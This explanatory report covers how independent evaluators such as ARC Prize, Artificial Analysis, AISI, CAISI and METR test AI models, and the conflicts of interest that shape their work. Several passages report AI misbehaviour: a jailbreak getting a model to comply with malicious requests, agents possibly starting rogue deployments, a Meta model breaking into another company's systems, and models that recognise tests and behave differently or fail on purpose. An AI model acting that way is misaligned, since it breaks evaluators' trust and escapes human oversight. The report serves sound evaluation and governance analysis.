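- private tasks, which it shares with very few people and uses for a prize competition

The semi-private tasks are less secret because ARC Prize has to send them to developers' servers. It requires developers to agree not to keep copies, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, still warns that the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 carry some risk.

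Hidden tasks can expose a system whose builders fitted it too closely to the public ones. In 2024, two systems scored 42% and 39% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. On the semi-private tasks, they scored 43% and 17%, as ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows. Harder tasks alone can't explain the second system's drop, because both systems took the same ones.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. If the gap narrows, models may have learned the hidden tasks. This check works less well for the best models, because the gap also narrows as both scores approach 100%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

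ARC Prize chooses which models to test, so a developer can't get a verified score just by asking. It normally requires a commercial model's API (the interface through which customers' software uses it) to bring in more than $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with many customers has to build a generally useful model, not one that is only good at puzzles. That is probably true of its main product, but a very large company can still tune a version of a model for a benchmark, as Meta did with Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena.

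ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-2 only once at each setting. For a model that solves 95% of 120 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, so GPT-6.2's lead could be luck.

Independent teams can also submit open-source systems. ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the system's public and semi-private results differ by no more than 3 points. That range is narrow for a test of this size. If the hidden tasks were a random sample, a legitimate system that solved half of them on average would fail this check by chance about half the time.

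### ARC Prize's sponsors

In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. By March 2026, ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed donations worth $713,500, plus an undisclosed amount from the investment firm a16z. Google was the largest named donor, with $100,000.

ARC Prize promises in its testing policy that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no special influence over its benchmarks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about its models. Three academics review the policy, but they don't check every result.

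The donation page is harder to reconcile with these promises. It says some donors may join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and that ARC Prize may invite significant contributors onto its board. There's no sign that a developer has used these benefits to help its own model, but ARC Prize could remove the doubt by limiting them to donors that don't build models.

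The foundation also gets publicity from developers. Its president, Greg Kamradt, joined OpenAI's broadcast announcing o3 in December 2024, and OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quoted him praising the model. This makes the benchmark better known, which a small non-profit needs, but it also gives ARC Prize a reason to stay on good terms with a company it tests.

### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

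In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize ran both tests, so OpenAI did not grade its own model.

The two harnesses resulted from a dispute earlier in the year. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

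OpenAI ran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on these games, up from 13.3% with the official harness, and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had a good case, because a customer using its latest software would normally get those features. But its score of 38.3% could not fairly be compared with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored on the semi-private games, because the two sets of games differ in difficulty and nobody had given Opus a harness designed by Anthropic.

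In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about it, was unacceptable. He considered general features that any customer could use fair, provided that whoever reported the score also disclosed the settings and the cost. He accepted that this could make comparisons between developers less equal.

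ARC Prize now runs ARC-AGI-3 in both ways. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep whatever notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness adds the developer's own features for managing long conversations. The choice between them can change which model is ahead:

| Model | Standard harness | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
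| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's standard score comes from another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and its 97.7% presumably comes from the adapted harness. If so, Fable leads GPT-6.2 by about nine points when both run on the same simple software, but trails it by two when each has its developer's features.

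The 100% score is more relevant to a company planning to build a product with OpenAI's latest tools, since its software would have the same features. The 70.3% score is more useful for comparing how well models manage with very little help. It also leaves room for improvement, while the adapted version of the test is saturated.

Neither harness is neutral. The standard one disadvantages models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. The adapted one lets the developer design part of the test conditions, even though ARC Prize runs the test. Chollet's rule would stop OpenAI from adding a guide to the games, but a developer could still improve a general feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

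An outside evaluator can at least publish a model's score with each harness. ARC Prize did so on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But its *Results* table gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The table shows a rise of 92 points, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, whereas the rise with the standard harness was 55 points.

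### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis began as a side project in 2023, when one of its founders, Micah Hill-Smith, was building a legal research assistant and couldn't find independent comparisons of models. Developers published scores, but each prompted its models differently. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith cites Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google prompted with an elaborate set of worked examples to beat GPT-4 on MMLU. Artificial Analysis therefore decided to run every test itself, in the same way for every model.

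Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Four categories each make up a quarter of the total:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The weights are a judgment about what matters. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's index score by 1.5 points, but the same gain on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, raises it by only 0.5.

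Version 5 came out in October 2026, after several partial updates. In January, version 4 dropped three tests whose results developers often advertised, including MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, according to VentureBeat. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. Updates in September removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models' scores had become too close to tell apart, and added AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 private tasks set in simulated business software. FrontierCode's tasks are also private. GDPval-AA, one of the headline tests in June, is no longer part of the index.

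These changes keep the index useful for comparing new models but make it a poor record of progress. The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 64.9 in June and 50 on one of the September versions because the test had changed. Raschka warns readers not to compare scores from different versions.

Artificial Analysis probably has no good way to stop developers from targeting whatever its index measures. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but fairly well understood, while creating a meaningful benchmark for the best models is much harder. Hill-Smith likewise expects such targeting and sees no remedy except new tests.

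The choice of tests can change the order of a ranking. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in a separate ranking, the Coding Agent Index. As a result, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The replacement was justified because some models had copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, but it also let Artificial Analysis reorder the leading products without rerunning most of its tests.

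Having an outside organisation run a test doesn't remove the problems its builders left in it. FrontierCode, for instance, still belongs to Cognition, which has commercial ties to OpenAI. Tests that account for at least 45% of the index also use an LLM for some of the grading, although on HLE-Diamond it only compares answers with the key. On AA-Briefcase, which sets long business projects, the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis assigns each check to one of the three, which limits the influence of any one company's model. But other developers' models are never judged by a model from their own family.

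### Who pays Artificial Analysis

The founders of Artificial Analysis say nobody pays to appear on its public website. The company earns its money from businesses that want help choosing AI products and from AI companies that want private tests. One of its reports advertises "AI Launch Support", which offers developers performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation".

Artificial Analysis is in a similar position to Arena. A favourable public ranking makes a launch more impressive, and the company sells launch services as well as producing the ranking. There's no evidence that a customer has bought a better score, and Artificial Analysis would lose much of its value to businesses if one did. But by the definition used for independent evaluators, it does have something to gain from developers.

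Artificial Analysis has a sensible check against developers that provide one model for testing before a launch and sell another. It opens accounts that don't carry its name and repeats the tests as an ordinary customer. The founders call this their "mystery shopper" policy and say developers accept it because they want the same check on their rivals. The check can't work until the public has access to the model, and a determined developer might still recognise the questions.

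### A different model, or one that refuses

ARC Prize's own tests of o3 show why it is useful to retest models after release. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in December 2024, a preview of the model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with relatively little computing power and 88% with much more. The version that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. The early result was accurate for the preview, but customers couldn't buy that version, which cost an estimated $200 per task even at the lower setting.

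Claude Fable 5 caused a different problem in June 2026. Anthropic screened every question for dangerous subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Depending on how a tester reached the model, a flagged question got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers dealt with this. Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmarks, published two sets of scores:

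| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

Two models together produced the 93.18%, and the 55.56% is a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science. A biologist choosing a model should look at both figures, because they show how often Fable itself will be unavailable and how well the substitute performs. Artificial Analysis published only the combined score, for which Opus answered about 8% of the tasks.

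Anthropic could also change its screening at any time, so a score from June might not apply to what customers got in July. Testing the model without the screening would measure its ability better, but outsiders could not access that version.

### Cost, access and terms of service

In its first months, Artificial Analysis spent hundreds of dollars on all its tests. Its costs have since grown enormously because agents work for longer and the company repeats many tests to reduce the effect of chance.

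ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in each of two harnesses, and all twelve runs exceeded that limit. They ranged from $17,332 to $49,791 and totalled about $358,500 at list prices, half the value of the donations ARC Prize had listed in March. OpenAI may have covered some of this, since ARC Prize accepts free computing from developers, but the published results don't show whether it did. An exception to the limit also helps whichever model gets it, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks as wrong.

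Developers decide which outsiders can test a model before its release. For example, *Claude Fable 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Fable 5. Early results get the most attention, so testers have an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

Early access also allows selective reporting. ARC Prize promises to publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of its release, but the promise doesn't cover a model the developer abandons after a bad score. But ARC Prize refuses to let developers tune repeatedly against its hidden tests, which makes it harder for them to try many versions of a model, as Meta did on Arena.

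Terms of service can prevent a test. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept questions sent to its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that were previously exempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that the purpose was to detect misuse and that staff could read the stored text only under controlled conditions. This may be a reasonable safety measure, but it conflicts with ARC Prize's rule against keeping copies, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5.

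Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in September, after complaints from business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that eligible customers could use the new model without Anthropic storing their questions. ARC Prize's results now include Fable 5 on the two older tests and Fable 5.2 on all three. But ARC Prize can't inspect Anthropic's servers, so it still has to trust Anthropic to keep any agreement to delete questions.

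### Which jobs change hands

Neither organisation takes over all five of the jobs that a developer can do when it tests its own model:

| Job | ARC Prize | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the items | Writes its own | Writes some and uses other people's |
| Paying for the work | Donors, including developers | Customers, including developers |
| Running the test | Runs it, sometimes with the developer's features | Runs it |
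| Grading the answers | Uses a program | Uses programs and LLM judges |
| Publishing the results | Publishes scores for the models it selects | Publishes public rankings and keeps its private work for customers separate |

Outside organisations help most clearly by running the test and publishing the result. They can apply the same rules to rival models and report scores that the developers would have left out. ARC Prize also writes and grades its test, which makes it the more independent of the two on those tasks.

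Developers still control access to their models and choose which results to advertise. OpenAI put the 99.9% result in the opening lines of its GPT-6 Astra launch announcement, but customers could get the 62.7% result from ARC Prize the same day.

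## Government institutes and auditors as judges

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis can test only the models that a developer sells or agrees to show them. They can't read the developer's training data or examine models it uses only internally. In the railway example, an outside tester would see Heron score 95% but might never learn that its developer had trained it on 50,000 timetable exercises. An auditor with access to the training records could find those exercises.

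Several proposals would use judges with inside access or legal standing, mainly government institutes and auditors. Most of this work concerns safety, and much of it checks a developer's claims about risk instead of ranking models. A developer that judges the safety of its own models has the same conflict of interest as one that runs its own benchmarks, and a wrong safety judgment can do more harm than a wrong benchmark score.

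### What independence requires

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company without being its employees. According to the letter, a developer should not own its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should have the same access as a senior employee doing similar work, including private conversations with staff, and should control its own report. The developer could ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, security and customers' data.

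The letter also asks for protection against lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report. Some signatories run organisations that would do this work and so stand to gain from more of it, but the conditions are still sensible. The conditions don't cover what a developer must do after a bad result. The newsletter Torchbearer Community summarises an argument by its co-founder, Gabriel Alfour, that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it.

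### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, sometimes before release. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer can't punish an unwelcome result by hiring someone else, but it can refuse them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The Next Web reported that when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the American scheme, any company could withdraw at any time and CAISI had no power to delay or block a release.

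In November 2024 the two institutes, which then had other names, published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. The institutes had tested the model before its release, but they published their report about four weeks after customers began using it.

Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a later test, for which AISI received an early version of another Anthropic model on 22 September 2025. AISI looked for misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as a model's attempts to preserve itself. It also changed important features of the simulated situations to check its results. Anthropic's outside testers gave the company summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them on the final version.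 This step matters because customers never use the early version.

In August 2026 the White House reviewed the US government's framework for evaluating advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to release it to the public, according to a Fortune newsletter (Nolan, 2026). Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". Secrecy can stop developers from preparing for particular questions, as a held-out set does, but it works less well when the largest developers have helped to review the framework and their smaller rivals haven't seen it.

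A government may also want a particular result. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. At the end of September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, a subject that the Trump administration, in its AI plan, had told CAISI to study.

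The difference in safeguards is far too large to be due to chance, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check at least part of the result. National interest probably affected the choice of rivals and topics more than it affected the scores. CAISI could also have tested whether American models repeat their own government's narratives, but the plan didn't require it. In the 2024 test of Claude, the institutes reported a serious weakness in an American company's product, which counts in their favour.

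### METR's reviews

METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review AI-written code, also checks developers' safety reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based this on evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

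For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents lacked the means to make it very hard to stop.

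The companies had no right to approve that report, and this was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. This allows selective reporting, because a company with alarming results could drop out. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that it needs good relations with developers and that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

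METR's next project gave it much closer access to one developer, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

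Even with this access, METR relied on benchmarks. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR couldn't confirm or rule out the second explanation from Anthropic's records alone.

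The visit also led METR to think that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Access without evidence

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report discloses the redactions and has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence.

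Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator can read thousands of documents and learn little if the developer chose them, and the public learns even less if the developer then removes the evidence from the report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, which have different tasks:

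- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect such things as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
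- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

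*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

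Mowshowitz argues that Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a judge. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to judge a company that might buy it.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. More access also creates risks. Nolan reports that one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a security test, after an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access.

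On 29 September, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers independent audits and internal controls, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges are still voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it published nothing in 2027.

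### Four levels of audit

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as their models. A model might pass every test while its developer leaves it open to theft, or uses a more dangerous version internally. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

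Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models.
- Level 2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. They suggest it as a near-term goal for the developers of the most capable models.
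- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

The levels would stop a developer from advertising a quick check as a full investigation. Brundage and colleagues would also have audits expire under set conditions, because a new version of a model can make last month's conclusion wrong. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's. Boards could see the full report, and the public might get a shorter or redacted one.

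The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. It also reports that customers and insurers might push developers to accept audits even if no law requires them. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well and would probably get more of it if governments adopted the plan.

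The main arrangements differ as follows:

| | AISI and CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | The developer, unless someone finds a better arrangement |
| Who chooses the tests | The institute, if the developer grants access | METR, within an agreed subject | The auditor, within a standard process |
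| What the judge sees | What the developer agrees to share | Internal data, staff and a private version of the risk report | Models, training, company records and staff, depending on the level |
| Who may publish | The institute or the developer, case by case | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The auditor and the developer, in full or shortened form |
| What follows a bad result | The developer decides | The developer decides | Perhaps lost insurance or government contracts, if insurers and governments require audits |

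### Moody's and the customers it rates

Wohnig and colleagues compare unchecked claims about AI to a financial market without credible oversight from "agencies like Moody's", which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's is an awkward example of independent oversight because the borrowers pay for their own ratings.

Moody's originally sold its ratings to investors, but since the early 1970s it has mainly charged the companies and governments that issue the debt. This lets everyone see the ratings for free, but a strict agency can lose business to a more lenient one. During the American housing boom, banks turned risky mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. The fees weren't the only cause, since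 the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest, for the same reason that publishing the best of 27 variants inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. If Heron's developer asked three honest auditors to test the model, each with forty questions of their own, and published only the highest score, that score would be on average 5 to 6 points too high.

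Regulators have tried several remedies in finance, and some of the proposals for AI resemble them:

| Remedy in finance | Nearest proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made banks pay for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities, even if they then hired another agency | Standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor (Brundage and colleagues) |
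| US rules keep the analysts who set ratings out of negotiations about fees | No payment that depends on the findings (AI Evaluator Forum) |
| After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies | An "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation (Brundage and colleagues) |
| US law makes an audit firm wait before it audits a client that has just hired one of its senior staff for a top financial job | Waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors (Brundage and colleagues) |

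None of these arrangements changes who pays. The most direct remedy would be to stop companies from choosing their own judges. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new mortgage security or similar product. The final law ordered a study first, and the regulator never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay AI auditors. One possibility is a common fund. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers fund FINRA jointly and can't switch to a gentler supervisor, so no single firm can buy leniency. An industry body may still go easy on the industry as a whole, which is one reason a government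 regulator oversees FINRA. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release.

A developer would still have some influence over an evaluator it didn't pay. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do another evaluation. Access can matter as much to an AI evaluator as money, and a developer can withdraw it without explaining why. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than changing who pays them.

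### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

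The code doesn't require a signatory to use an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

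American states have moved more slowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss weaknesses in that law and in New York's RAISE Act. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028.

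The Illinois law will make audits harder to avoid, but the developer will still hire its own auditor, much as a bank commissions a credit rating. A compliance audit also checks whether a company follows its rules, so readers may learn little from it about what the company's models can do. A developer could pass while its benchmark scores remained unreliable.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with no conflict of interest and full access can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability might behave more safely during a test than afterwards. If the model can also deceive, it could appear harmless to its examiners and then act differently once people use it.

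Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Brundage calls the difficulty of making AI evaluations proof against deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but a language model might learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer could give an auditor misleading evidence.

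A model that can recognise when it is being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve a hard mathematics problem, though it could fail one on purpose. But a model that recognises a test of honesty can easily give the honest answer. Secret questions don't prevent this, because a new question can still look like a test.

For this reason, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Its project at OpenAI will also check whether models tried to undermine the controls on them during employees' ordinary work. A model has less reason to suspect a test during such work, and an outside evaluator can see records of it only if the developer shares them.
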